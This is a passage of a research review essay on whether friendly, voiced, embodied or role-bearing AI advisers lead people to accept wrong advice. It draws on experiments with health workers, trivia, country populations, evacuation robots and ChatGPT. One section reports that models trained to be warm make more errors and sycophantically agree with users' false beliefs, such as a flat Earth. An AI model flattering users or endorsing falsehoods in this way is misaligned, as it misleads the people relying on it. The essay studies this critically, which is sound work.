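Four chatbots gave the advice. A neutral one only stated it. A friend-like one described what a fellow health worker in the area had said or done, sometimes naming her. A third gave a statistic about local health workers, such as that 81% of them do the same. The fourth cited the state health department's guidelines.

The workers said they would follow 90% of the friend-like chatbot's wrong advice on routine questions and 100% on harder ones. For the neutral chatbot, the figures were 55.6% and 53.3%, and for the health department's chatbot they were 9.1% and 7.1%. The workers also liked the friend-like chatbot best, choosing it in 53 of its 61 head-to-head comparisons with the other chatbots. They chose the health department's chatbot in 11 of its comparisons.

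These percentages come from very small groups: 34 of 36 wrong answers for the friend-like chatbot, 18 of 33 for the neutral one and 2 of 25 for the health department's. But the differences are too large to dismiss as chance.

The table compares the three experiments that included both right and wrong advice. The trivia percentages are the estimates given above for an average participant, and the health-worker percentages combine routine and harder questions.

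| Experiment | Right advice accepted, plain style | Right advice accepted, warmer style | Wrong advice accepted, plain style | Wrong advice accepted, warmer style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (Yazan and colleagues) | 75% | 85% | 35% | 53% |
| Country populations (Mizrak and colleagues) | 26% | 39% | 24% | 32% |
| Health workers (Wadhwa and colleagues) | 84% | 86% | 55% | 94% |

A lower acceptance threshold doesn't explain the health workers' results. A threshold low enough to raise acceptance of wrong advice from 55% to 94% should also have raised acceptance of right advice to about 99%, but acceptance of right advice hardly changed. Taken at face value, the results show that the friend-like chatbot made the workers much worse at telling right advice from wrong. The evidence is thin, because the workers judged only 28 pieces of right advice from that chatbot and the questions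 were not perfectly balanced between chatbots.

Friendliness may not be the reason. The friend-like chatbot also reported that a colleague had followed the advice, which would be a sensible reason to consider it if it were true. One worker, unsure what to do, said she believed the advice because another health worker knows "what happens in our kind of village". The chatbot that gave statistics also appealed to colleagues' behaviour, but without a personal story. Workers accepted 20 of its 29 wrong answers (69%), a rate between those for the neutral and friend-like chatbots. This is consistent with colleagues' endorsement accounting for part of the effect and the story for the rest, but the numbers are too small to tell.

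The result for the health department's chatbot is surprising because people might be expected to defer to an official voice even when it is wrong. A possible explanation is that the workers had trained on the department's real guidelines and could recognise a false one. They had no such way to check what a colleague had done. Wadhwa and colleagues quote a worker who knew the right answer but noticed the mistake only because she "slowed down and compared" when she saw the official style. If this explanation is right, an official tone wouldn't protect people who don't already know the guidelines. The woman who asks her kitchen assistant about warfarin and ibuprofen might be more easily misled by an assistant that claimed to speak for the health service.

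### An assistant that argued against experts

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) got a different result in a second experiment, reported in *Personalized to Persuade*. They told 407 people in the UK about Harborview, an invented city facing worsening floods. In the scenario, experts had assessed a planned flood barrier and recommended a budget to cover its risks, which would leave less money for other public services. Participants approved or rejected the budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. They then talked to an AI assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Afterwards they answered both questions again.

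The assistant used the same counterarguments with everyone, but the researchers varied its style in two ways. The warm version praised the participant's questions and used emojis, while the neutral version did neither. Some warm and some neutral versions also explained their points with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

The neutral assistant without personal analogies was the most persuasive, in that it reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding warmth alone made it less persuasive by about 7 points out of 100 (p = .031), and so did adding analogies alone (p = .033). The assistant with both warmth and analogies was about as persuasive as the neutral one without analogies.

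Warmth made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive among people who didn't get personal analogies, but about 4 points more persuasive among those who did (−7.2 + 11.3, where 11.3 is the interaction in the researchers' model). Averaged over both groups, the effect of warmth was only about −1.5 points, so the result doesn't mean that warmth generally makes an AI less persuasive.

Neither warmth nor analogies detectably changed people's decisions. The standardised effect of warmth on the final decision was −0.04, with a confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.12. The assistant was very influential even in its plainest form. Depending on the version, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking to the assistant, while only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it later approved it.

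The lack of a difference doesn't rule out an effect of tone. Roughly 290 people approved the budget at first, or about 145 for each tone, so the comparison has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points in either direction. It could easily have missed an effect as large as the 8-point rise in harmful switching that Mizrak and colleagues found.

The experiment also couldn't detect over-reliance, because the researchers gave neither the experts nor the assistant a correct answer. The researchers measured perceived warmth, perceived personalisation and trust, but not presence.

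### Why the results might differ

Yazan and colleagues suggest that their neutral assistant may already have seemed warm enough in the flood experiment, since people rated its warmth at 4.49 out of 7. This can't explain why warmth mattered in the trivia experiment, where the neutral chatbot scored even higher, at 4.78. The warm style also raised perceived warmth by about the same amount in both experiments, roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation.

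Low stakes don't distinguish the experiments either. The researchers point out that a wrong decision about an invented city has no personal consequences, but the same is true of being wrong about the population of Poland, and style had a clear effect in that experiment.

The setting may matter more. Praise and emojis might seem harmless from a chatbot answering trivia questions, but out of place, or even manipulative, from one trying to change someone's mind about a public budget. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that praise and tailoring may have made the attempt to persuade more obvious, and that emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent.

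The studies also differed in how much information people had besides the chatbot's tone. Mizrak and colleagues' AI named a country without giving a reason, so participants could judge the advice only by its tone and their own knowledge. The flood assistant presented detailed arguments and answered questions about them. If those arguments were the main reason people changed their answers, tone would have added little, which would fit the high rate of switching in every version. To test this, researchers could have a warm and a neutral chatbot give the same wrong answer, with and without arguments. If the explanation is right, warmth should matter less when the chatbot gives arguments.

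Chance may also have played a part. In the trivia experiment, the effect of warmth on agreement with wrong answers had a p-value of .030, and the researchers also tested its effect on several other outcomes. In the flood experiment, the finding that warmth alone reduced persuasion had a p-value of .031. One such result in either direction would not be very surprising even if warmth had no effect. The result from the population questions is much more secure. Its p-values were below .001 for both kinds of switching, and it stayed about the same when the researchers left out any one of the six questions.

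There is fairly good evidence that a chatbot's style can make people accept more wrong answers, but only weak evidence that cheerfulness is enough. The clearest effect came from a message that responded to what the person had just chosen, whereas praise and emojis can be the same for everyone.

### Whether presence was responsible

A message that responds to someone's choice might well make the AI feel more present. But the two experiments by Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, the experiment on country populations, and the experiment with health workers did not include a social presence scale. Liao and Sundar attribute their result to people's beliefs about machines. We therefore know more about the effects of a chatbot's style than about the effects of feeling that it is present. Little research seems to relate presence ratings directly to the wrong answers people accept.

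Mizrak and colleagues' measure of perceived social intelligence is the closest thing to a presence rating in these experiments. Participants rated eight statements about whether the AI seemed able to recognise, anticipate and adapt to people's thoughts and behaviour. This overlaps with the parts of the Networked Minds inventory about whether a partner understands one's messages and feelings. The understanding message raised the average rating from 2.89 to 3.46 out of 5, or about 0.64 standard deviations, and participants also reported feeling more understood.

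However, the ratings don't clearly explain the extra mistakes. When the researchers controlled for how authoritative and reliable people found the AI and how far they had suspended their own judgement, perceived social intelligence had no significant direct association with harmful switching. There was a significant indirect association, since people who found the AI socially intelligent also tended to find it authoritative and reliable, and people who found it authoritative and reliable tended to have switched wrongly more often. But the estimate for the whole path from the assigned message through perceived social intelligence to harmful switching was 0.025, with a confidence interval from −0.004 to 0.055, which includes zero.

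Participants rated the AI only after making all six decisions, which is a more serious problem for this analysis than the usual weakness of mediation analysis. Someone who had abandoned four answers on the AI's advice might call it perceptive to feel better about listening to it. Mizrak and colleagues caution that their ratings can't establish what came first. If participants instead rated the AI's presence after the first two questions, researchers could count how many wrong and right answers they accept on the remaining questions.

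### Warm models may make more mistakes

In the experiments that compared warm and plain versions, both gave the same advice. Outside the laboratory, making a chatbot warmer can also change what it says. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took chatbots' replies from real conversations with people and rewrote them in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same. They then trained five language models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version.

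The warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. On average, warmth training raised the error rate by about 7.4 points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages.

The warm models were especially likely to go wrong when the user had already stated a false belief. Their error rate was then 11 percentage points higher than the original models'. In the paper's example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model politely corrects them, while the warm one sympathizes and tells them they are right.

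Training a model on almost anything can damage it, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style. These models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models scored nearly as well as the originals on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge, except that the smallest one lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm training seems to have made the models less likely to contradict people while mostly preserving their ability to answer correctly.

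A developer can also make a chatbot warmer by instructing it to be warm. In an earlier version of the same paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) found that such instructions also reduced accuracy, but by less and not as consistently. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may lose less accuracy when made warmer.

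The loss of accuracy from warmth training matters for the argument that a lower acceptance threshold can do some good. Suppose a plain chatbot gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, and people accept its answers at the rates estimated from the trivia experiment. The table compares it with a warm chatbot that gives the same answers, and with a warm chatbot that is less accurate by the average amount lost in warmth training.

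| | Plain chatbot | Warm style, same answers | Warm style, less accurate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers given, out of 100 | 20 | 20 | about 27 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 7 | about 11 | about 15 |
| Right answers accepted | 60 | 68 | about 62 |

When the answers are the same, the warm style leads people to accept eight more right answers and about four more wrong ones, which might be acceptable for unimportant questions. When the warm chatbot's answers are less accurate, people accept only about two more right answers and about eight more wrong ones. These figures combine results from different models and different questions, so they are only an illustration, but they show that an experiment with fixed answers could make a warm chatbot look considerably safer than it is.

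Experiments that count how often people change their answers after advice could also miss the kind of mistake warm models are most prone to, which is agreeing with a false belief. If the woman in the kitchen tells her assistant that she thinks ibuprofen is fine with warfarin, and it warmly agrees, her answer stays the same. A researcher who counted only changes would conclude that the assistant had not influenced her, even if its agreement stopped her from calling a pharmacist.

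## Do a voice, a face or a body add to reliance?

Adding a voice can make people rate the same answers as more accurate. In one experiment, people who talked to an AI avatar followed its advice more often than people who typed to a chatbot. But studies comparing text, voices and avatars have rarely included wrong answers, so most can't show whether the extra acceptance was a mistake. In the best-known experiments where people followed a faulty machine, the machines were robots with both a body and an apparent job.

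### What each channel adds to text

A voice adds timing and tone. People who are unsure of an answer often pause first, while a quick, even reply suggests that they know. A synthetic voice may sound equally sure of everything, in which case its tone doesn't help a listener judge whether a particular answer is right. A face adds gaze, which shows where someone is attending, and expressions, such as a frown when a customer mentions that she takes warfarin. A body adds a place in the room, so people can turn towards it or step back from it. A voice can partly do this without a body if it seems to come from the sofa instead of the listener's headphones.

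Spoken answers are harder to check than written ones, whether or not the AI feels present. A reader can reread an answer or compare it with a leaflet, while a listener has to remember it. If people accepted more wrong answers from a voice than from text, this alone could be the reason.

### The same answers with speech added

In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn and colleagues (2024) avoided that problem by keeping the text on the screen and adding speech. They had 2,165 US adults, aged 18 to 90, ask what looked like a large language model 20 ready-made questions about health, careers, medications, travel and cooking. Some people only read the answers, while others also heard them read in a synthetic female voice. Each answer began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found", but was otherwise worded the same for everyone.

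People who heard the voice saw the system as more humanlike and rated its answers as more accurate. The voice had no detectable effect on how trustworthy they found the system overall, how risky they thought a wrong answer would be, or whether they said they would check the answer elsewhere. Its effect on perceived accuracy was larger than average for health questions and smaller for medication and career questions.

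Saying "I" had much less effect, with no overall change in anthropomorphism, perceived accuracy or trust. It made answers about medications seem more accurate and less risky, but had the opposite effect on answers about careers. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" made the system sound like an expert on medications and like someone giving an opinion on careers. They didn't predict this pattern, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

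The experiment detected no effect on overall trust, and that result deserves more weight than most null results in this field. With roughly 1,080 people in each group, it would probably have detected a difference of about 0.12 standard deviations, which is about half the average effect of voice on trust in the earlier experiments that Xu and colleagues pooled.

The voice led people to anthropomorphise the system more, but they did not detectably trust it more than people who only read. Even so, people who anthropomorphised the system more also rated it as much more trustworthy, so researchers using a mediation analysis would probably have concluded that the voice raised trust through anthropomorphism.

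The accuracy ratings come closer to measuring reliance than a general trust rating does, because they concern particular answers. But nobody had to act on an answer, and Cohn and colleagues did not test whether the ratings matched the answers' actual accuracy. They describe a 2018 experiment by Torre and colleagues that did measure behaviour. People invested more money with a system that had a standard southern British accent than with one that had a regional accent, but only when the system paid good returns.

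### Choices after talking or typing

Cohn's participants clicked through prepared questions, but in later studies people have held real conversations with language models. The most useful of these studies on reliance is *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026), which recorded what 576 US adults chose after talking about sustainable shopping.

Participants chose one product from each of four pairs, such as two shampoos at the same price, one with less packaging. Most then spent at least five minutes with an AI and chose again. Some typed to a text chatbot, and others spoke aloud with an avatar of a beluga whale, the activist Greta Thunberg, the actor Emma Watson or an unnamed woman. A final group had no conversation.

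The fairest comparison is between the unnamed woman and the chatbot, because both had an ordinary persona and the same facts about packaging. After adjustment for first choices and personal characteristics, people who spoke with the woman chose 0.40 more low-packaging products out of four (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.67), or about ten percentage points per choice. The chatbot had almost no effect compared with no conversation (0.002).

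Participants rated the unnamed woman and the chatbot as equally credible, at 4.69 out of 7. Their ratings for trustworthiness alone were also close, at 4.62 and 4.57, although the true difference could be as large as about 0.45 points. A researcher with only these ratings would have concluded that the avatar made no difference.

The actual cause of the difference is harder to identify. The avatars were still images, so changes in gaze or expression can't explain it. The remaining possible causes are the voice, the picture and participants speaking their own replies. Telling someone aloud that you could switch to refills may feel more like a commitment than typing it does.

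The two AIs also used somewhat different words. An automatic classifier, which nobody had checked against human judgement, found appeals to personal experience in about 10% of the unnamed woman's stretches of conversation and 2% of the chatbot's. The experiment had no presence scale, so it can't show whether people who felt more presence followed more of the advice.

Following the advice was also not a mistake, since the researchers wanted people to choose less packaging and no participant had to spot bad advice. The choices were hypothetical, and even people who had no conversation chose an average of 0.57 more low-packaging products the second time. Some participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see, and a spoken conversation may have made this more obvious. Neither the unnamed woman nor the chatbot made people detectably more willing to donate to a climate cause or share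 climate information. Two months later, among the half of participants who returned, people assigned to the unnamed woman no longer differed significantly from those who had no conversation.

### When presence rises and other judgements don't

*Auditorily Embodied Conversational Agents* gives the clearest evidence that a stronger sense of company need not improve people's opinion of an AI. In its experiment, 24 people had four three-minute chats with an AI through headphones that left their ears open to the room. In some chats, the voice seemed to move around the room. In some, people also heard what sounded like the AI doing things there, such as pouring water or assembling toy blocks.

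| Measure | Voice located in the room | Activity sounds added |
|---|---|---|
| Co-presence | Higher | Higher |
| Attention | No clear change | Lower |
| Understanding of messages | No clear change | Lower |
| Understanding of emotions | No clear change | No clear change |
| Likeability | No clear change | Lower |
| Social attraction | No clear change | Lower, mainly when the sounds had no location |

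The activity sounds made the AI seem more present and less pleasant to talk to. Thirteen of the 24 people said it seemed distracted, and one found this disrespectful. They had apparently started to expect a person's manners from the AI, and it would be rude for a person to play with blocks while someone was talking.

*Auditorily Embodied Conversational Agents* has no separate result for trust, because trustworthiness was only one of the five ratings averaged into its likeability score. It also had no task in which people could accept or reject advice. The researchers planned for 24 people based on an effect size they called small, but which is medium by the usual convention, so they could have missed a small effect of the voice's location on likeability.

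Most of the other studies that seem to show presence or empathy rising without any change in trust or behaviour are weaker evidence than they look. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite two, and say one found that embodiment increased presence "but not reliably healthy snack choice". In that study, *Artificial social influence via human-embodied AI agent interaction in immersive virtual reality* (Lim, Schmälzle and Bente, 2024), 60 people discussed nutrition with an AI health coach. Forty met the coach as a person sitting in a virtual living room, and 20 typed to it. Afterwards the researchers offered everyone a snack, supposedly as thanks, and noted whether they took something like nuts or something like cookies.

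The virtual coach raised people's sense of presence more than text did, but mostly their sense of place. On a five-point scale, their sense of being in the place itself averaged 3.57 with the virtual coach and 2.35 with text, a difference of about 1.7 standard deviations. The difference was about 1.2 standard deviations for sharing a place with the coach, and only about 0.6 for feeling psychologically connected to it (3.16 against 2.81).

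In the 2024 version of the study, Lim and colleagues compared snack choices only within virtual reality, to see whether it mattered if the coach's gender matched the participant's. They did not compare them with the choices of people who had typed, so the snack result is not evidence about embodiment. With groups of 40 and 20, such a comparison could have reliably detected only a difference of nearly 40 percentage points or more, so finding no difference would have been weak evidence against an effect.

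In *Future You*, the other study they cite, Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 92 US adults talk to an AI that played them 30 years from now. One group typed to it, one heard it in a clone of their own voice, and one saw an aged portrait of themselves that spoke and moved. A control group talked to a neutral voice that did not play their future self. Ratings of trust and persuasiveness did not differ significantly between the four groups.

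The study had no social presence scale, so this result doesn't show that presence rose without trust. The closest measure was realism, and people rated the moving portrait no more realistic (5.41 out of 7) than the text version (5.71), which also showed the aged portrait, but as a still picture. With 23 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more between two versions, around three times the average effect of voice on trust that Xu and colleagues found.

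In the study, people who typed mostly discussed careers and business (53% of the messages), while those who used the voice or moving portrait talked more about the meaning and course of their lives. If people raise different subjects when they speak, they also get different advice, so a researcher comparing how much advice each group accepts would need to give every group the same questions.

### A face on a different chatbot

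*Facial expressions in conversational AI* (Petr and De Sainte Maresville, 2025) tested a chatbot face that reacted to what people wrote. Forty-eight students at a French university each used two chatbots: Kuki, which had a simple animated face that smiled or looked concerned, and ChatGPT, which had only text. Students rated Kuki higher for empathy (3.23 against 2.45 out of 5) but lower for the quality of its advice (2.90 against 3.44). Trust did not differ significantly between the two.

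This comparison is hard to interpret because Kuki and ChatGPT are different chatbots, and the students had already used ChatGPT for coursework. They may have rated Kuki's advice lower because it was worse. If so, Kuki's face did not stop them from judging the advice correctly.

Petr and De Sainte Maresville also conclude that the face increased satisfaction, but this result seems to be reversed. If they coded the two chatbots in the same way throughout, their statistical model puts satisfaction at about 2.66 for Kuki, which had the face, and 3.96 for ChatGPT. That order is more plausible, since people are usually more satisfied with the chatbot whose advice they think is better. To isolate the effect of the face, a researcher would have to compare the same chatbot with and without it and keep the replies the same.

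*Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is an even smaller study, of how embodiment affects conversations about stress and self-doubt. Ten psychology practitioners pretended to be young people seeking support, and a human mediator could edit the AI's replies before the practitioners saw them. Ten people are far too few for a slight preference for a voice alone or for a virtual human to be meaningful. The practitioners may also have judged the AI as professionals, and not as young people seeking support would.

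Nowak and Biocca's experiment with virtual partners showed that more realistic faces don't reliably increase the sense of presence. People of different ages may respond differently to voices, so a voice could affect some age groups even if its average effect is zero.

### Comfort and security risk

A friendly voice might also affect how people judge risks other than wrong answers. Andrew Chen of the University of Kansas and his colleagues surveyed 277 voice assistant users, as described in KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks*. People who found their assistant more humanlike tended to enjoy it more, and those who enjoyed it more tended to see less security risk in it and be less inclined to give it up. In their statistical model, the researchers found no direct link between humanlikeness and perceived risk, only an indirect one through enjoyment.

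Chen interprets the survey to mean that people who like an assistant's voice tend to trust it and "forget about the security risk". The survey doesn't establish that, because nobody assigned people to different voices. People who worry little about privacy may find it easier to enjoy an assistant that listens to them at home.

Enjoying the assistant shows only that people are comfortable with it. Thinking it safer because they enjoy it would be misplaced trust, but the survey did not compare the risk people perceived with the actual risk.

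An experiment could test whether a humanlike voice leads people to misplace their trust or only makes them more comfortable. Researchers could give people an assistant with either a humanlike or a flat voice, truthfully tell them whether it keeps or deletes recordings, and measure how much private information they share. If people shared less when recordings were kept with the flat-voiced assistant but not with the humanlike one, the humanlike voice would have made them worse at responding to a real risk. If both groups became equally careful, the humanlike voice would only have made the assistant more pleasant to use. Neither result would show whether people believe what the assistant tells them.

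### Robots, bodies and jobs

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes a staged emergency in which people followed a robot. The robot first guided participants to a meeting room, taking half of them on a detour into the wrong room. Later an alarm sounded and artificial smoke filled the corridor. The robot pointed towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building instead of the way people had come in. All 26 participants followed it, including those who had just seen it make a mistake.

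In small follow-up tests, the robot directed people towards a dark room with no visible exit, and most still did not leave the way they had come in. In Robinette and colleagues' earlier computer simulations of similar scenarios, people were less willing to trust a robot that had made mistakes. The robot's physical presence could explain the difference, but so could the real smoke and alarm, which leave people less time to think.

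The study doesn't show that the robot's body made people obey, because it didn't compare the robot with an illuminated arrow or a loudspeaker, which people might have followed just as readily. The robot was a wheeled machine with pointers for arms and an illuminated sign identifying it as an emergency guide robot. Following it in the main experiment may also have been reasonable, since an emergency guide might have had information that the usual route was blocked. Only 13 people had seen it guide badly, so the result is compatible with up to about a quarter of such people refusing to follow it.

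Two other experiments come closer to separating the effect of a robot's body from that of its apparent role. In *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents*, Bainbridge, Hart and colleagues (2011) had people work with the same robot either in the room or over live video. Participants cooperated with it on ordinary tasks in both cases, but when it asked them to throw books in the bin, they were more likely to comply if it was in the room. Physical presence therefore seems to increase compliance, at least with odd requests. The participants may also have assumed that the researchers would not let a robot destroy anything valuable.

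Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, kept the robot's body the same and changed its job. The robot stood outside a locked student residence and asked passers-by to let it in. Only 3 of 16 people who were on their own did so (19%), but 16 of 21 (76%) did when it appeared to be delivering food for an invented company. Although the groups were small, so large a difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The delivery gave people a reason to think the robot belonged there, and nobody checked whether the company existed.

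None of these robots conversed with people the way AI does now, but the experiments suggest that an effect attributed to a voice or a face could instead come from an apparent job. An assistant that speaks in a pharmacy's app, for example, has both a voice and a role. To separate their effects, researchers could present the same assistant as either a pharmacy service or a general helper, have it answer in speech or in text, and include some wrong answers.

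## Is advice followed because the adviser feels present or because it seems competent?

On factual questions, people seem to follow an AI's advice mainly because they think it knows the answer, not because they feel someone is there. The evidence is indirect, since few researchers have measured presence, perceived competence and acceptance of wrong answers in the same people. Presence and perceived competence also tend to occur together. For example, a reply that refers to what someone has just said can make a chatbot seem both more present and more intelligent.

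### Four explanations

One explanation is social pressure. The woman in the kitchen feels that the assistant is there, so she goes along with it because contradicting it would feel rude. This pressure should matter most when the adviser can see what she decides, since otherwise she could thank it politely and still leave the ibuprofen in the packet.

Another explanation is the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality spreads to others. When the assistant responds to what a user said about her headache, she concludes that it understands her and assumes that something so perceptive must also know about drugs. She then believes the answer and would act on it even in private. Telling her how often the assistant is wrong about drug interactions should weaken the effect.

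Feeling comfortable with the AI might also make people less careful. Someone who relaxes might listen less closely and not read the leaflet in a medicine packet. If so, the feeling of presence would do the most harm when a careful person could have caught the mistake, and little harm when only an expert could have.

A belief that machines are objective would have the opposite effect. Someone who thinks machines have no moods or biases may accept an answer from a flat, robotic voice because it sounds like a machine. A chatty assistant with a human voice would lose some of that advantage. Liao and Sundar explained their result by a less favourable belief, that machines are too mechanical to make subjective judgements. Making an AI seem less like a machine could therefore raise or lower acceptance, depending on which belief matters for the question.

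| Explanation | Predicted effect of a more personlike adviser | What would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Social pressure | People accept more answers, right and wrong | The effect shrinks when people decide in private |
| Halo | People accept more answers, right and wrong | People also rate the adviser as more competent, and the effect shrinks when they know its accuracy |
| Reduced vigilance | People accept more wrong answers, mainly those with a detectable flaw | People check less or read less closely |
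| Machine objectivity | People accept fewer answers to factual questions | The effect reverses on questions of taste or feeling |

### Attributed intelligence and attributed experience

The most detailed evidence on the mental states people attribute to an AI adviser comes from *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025). In the study, 410 US adults answered 40 questions about which of two countries, such as Colombia and Germany, had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw the answer ChatGPT had supposedly chosen and could change their own. These answers actually came from people who had done the task earlier, which let the researchers control the accuracy of the advice.

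Participants also rated ChatGPT's capacity for 20 mental states from 1 to 100, some before the questions and some after. The ratings fell into two groups, intelligence (such as reasoning, memory and planning) and experience (such as happiness, fear and guilt). ChatGPT averaged 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

When the advice conflicted with their first answer, people switched 58% of the time. Each extra point of intelligence they attributed to ChatGPT was associated with about 0.31 percentage points more switching (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.46). A 25-point difference in attributed intelligence, about one standard deviation, would therefore correspond to roughly 8 percentage points more switching. Colombatto and colleagues call this a strong relationship. The evidence that it exists is strong, but the difference is modest compared with the standard deviation of people's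 switching rates, which was more than 35 percentage points.

Among people who attributed the same intelligence to ChatGPT, those who attributed more experience to it switched less (coefficient −1.04, confidence interval −2.04 to −0.04). This coefficient is larger in size than the one for intelligence, but the model also included an interaction between the two ratings, so it probably describes people who thought ChatGPT had no intelligence. The decline was probably much smaller for a typical participant.

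People who gave ChatGPT higher ratings on a separate question about whether it was conscious took its advice slightly less often (a correlation of −.10). A Bayesian analysis favoured no correlation over a positive one by about 50 to 1. Yet the same people reported more trust in ChatGPT's advice in general (.25), so here too, trust ratings alone would have been misleading about whether people followed the advice.

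An adviser can seem competent without being so. The advice was right 62.5% of the time and people's own first answers 62.7%, so there was little to gain by switching. The reported averages imply that people switched in about 60% of cases where the advice was right and 57% where it was wrong, and their accuracy hardly changed. People can evidently over-trust an adviser just because they think it is clever, even when it appears only as a name and a choice on a screen.

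The study can't establish that believing ChatGPT was intelligent caused people to switch. Someone who knows little about populations may both think highly of ChatGPT and need its help, and someone who has switched repeatedly may call it intelligent to justify switching. The second explanation looks less likely, because people who rated ChatGPT's intelligence before the questions gave about the same ratings as people who did so afterwards. To test the cause, an experiment would have to change how intelligent or emotional the AI seems while keeping its answers the same.

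Attributed experience also differs from felt presence, because it is a belief about what ChatGPT can feel, while presence is a feeling about the current encounter. The man disputing his bill felt presence without holding that belief. Some of the *intelligence* ratings are closer to presence, because they include attention and communication, which resemble parts of the Networked Minds inventory. The negative result for experience therefore doesn't show that presence makes people reject advice.

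### Liking one agent and following another

Four studies with AI voices at the Georgia Institute of Technology are more direct evidence against making an adviser humanlike. Scott-Sharoni (2025), in *Challenging the Benefit of Anthropomorphism on Human-AI Collaboration with AI Voice Agents*, reports that people generally preferred a humanlike agent but didn't reliably do what it recommended.

In the first study, people answered trivia questions, learned the AI's answer and could then change their own. Those who saw the AI as more humanlike liked it more but changed their answers less. This is another correlation, and people who already doubted the AI's answers might have seen it differently for other reasons.

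The next study compared a humanlike agent with a robotic one on moral questions, such as what to do after being undercharged in a restaurant. People conformed less to the humanlike agent, whether it behaved morally or immorally. They seem to have been more reluctant to follow it in general, rather than better at rejecting bad advice. If so, bad advice would be riskier coming from the robotic agent.

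People then played a prisoner's dilemma with an agent, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. According to Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025), cooperation with the humanlike agent fell over time, while cooperation with the robotic one stayed steady. People retaliated against the humanlike agent even when this lowered their own score. They seem to have treated it more like a person, which made them less cooperative because social habits include holding grudges as well as being polite.

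In the last study, which used a simulated self-driving car, compliance depended on the agent, the car's driving style and the situation, although people consistently preferred the humanlike agent. These results don't establish Georgia Tech's general conclusion that "robotic beats relatable" when safety and compliance matter.

Georgia Tech attributes the pattern to a tendency to see machines as more objective than humans. Scott-Sharoni proposes that people unconsciously expect better social performance from a humanlike AI than from a plain machine or another human. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by looking at how people respond to the first piece of advice. If a human voice makes an AI seem less objective, people should follow its advice less from the start, but if the voice raises their expectations, they should follow it less mainly after the AI has disappointed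 them.

Other experiments don't show the same penalty for sounding human. In a general knowledge quiz, Schreuter found that people conformed more often to an assistant with a human voice than to one that communicated by text. This doesn't contradict the Georgia Tech results, because the difference could have come from hearing speech rather than from the voice being humanlike. *How voice and helpfulness shape perceptions in human–agent teams* reports an experiment that varied an agent's voice and how helpful its contributions were. Helpfulness affected how intelligent and trustworthy the agent seemed, but voice had no significant effect on either.

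Adding more advisers doesn't seem to create much pressure either. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people received advice from several AIs, and any pressure to conform that came from making the AIs more humanlike was too weak to reliably change people's accuracy. Some people did respond to such pressure, so the average may hide a minority who find it hard to disagree.

### Human advisers

If people followed advice mainly because the adviser felt present, they should follow human advisers more than chatbots, since humans usually feel more present. But people also think humans and machines are good at different things, so which adviser they follow more may depend on the task.

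*Social influences in the digital era* (Riva, Aureli and Silvestrini, 2022) reports tests of this in Milan, using one task that had a right answer and one that didn't. In the first, 156 people had seven seconds to estimate how many dots were in each of eight pictures, which had between 138 and 288. They then saw the pictures again with two estimates, one labelled as coming from an AI and the other from a human. One estimate was always 15% too high and the other 15% too low, and the researchers varied which one was labelled as the AI's.

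People's new estimates differed from the AI's by 26% on average and from the human's by 31%. Although the AI and the human had been equally wrong, 121 people said the AI had been more accurate, 21 said the human had and 14 said neither. When people later estimated the number of dots without advice, those who had seen a high AI estimate still gave higher numbers than those who had seen a low one. Politeness would not explain why the advice still influenced people after the advisers had gone, but they might have remembered the numbers.

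For the other task, 102 people looked at dreamlike pictures from the card game *Dixit* and judged which of two concepts fitted each better. The researchers attributed one concept to an AI and the other to a human. This time people leaned slightly towards the human, with an average answer about a quarter of a point from the middle of a scale from 1 to 11.

The Milan results fit the idea that people match the adviser to the task, but they are a weak test of presence because neither adviser gave more than a number or a concept. Riva and colleagues also didn't measure what mental states people attributed to the advisers.

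In *Chatbots as decision aids*, a study in Lorraine, Amiot, Charoy and Dinet (2023) had 48 people answer 20 multiple-choice questions about wilderness survival while talking to an adviser over a messaging app. For half of them the adviser was COCCO, supposedly a chatbot, and for the other half it was Hugo, supposedly a researcher. The same experimenter secretly played both, following the same script. On some questions the adviser contradicted whatever the participant had answered, sometimes with a hint, and the participant could then change their answer.

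| What came with the contradiction | Changed answer for COCCO | Changed answer for Hugo |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 50% | 12.8% |
| A hint the assistant offered | 72.6% | 47% |
| A hint the participant requested | 83.3% (of 12 cases) | 50% (of 6 cases) |
| **All contradictions** | **63.7%** | **31%** |

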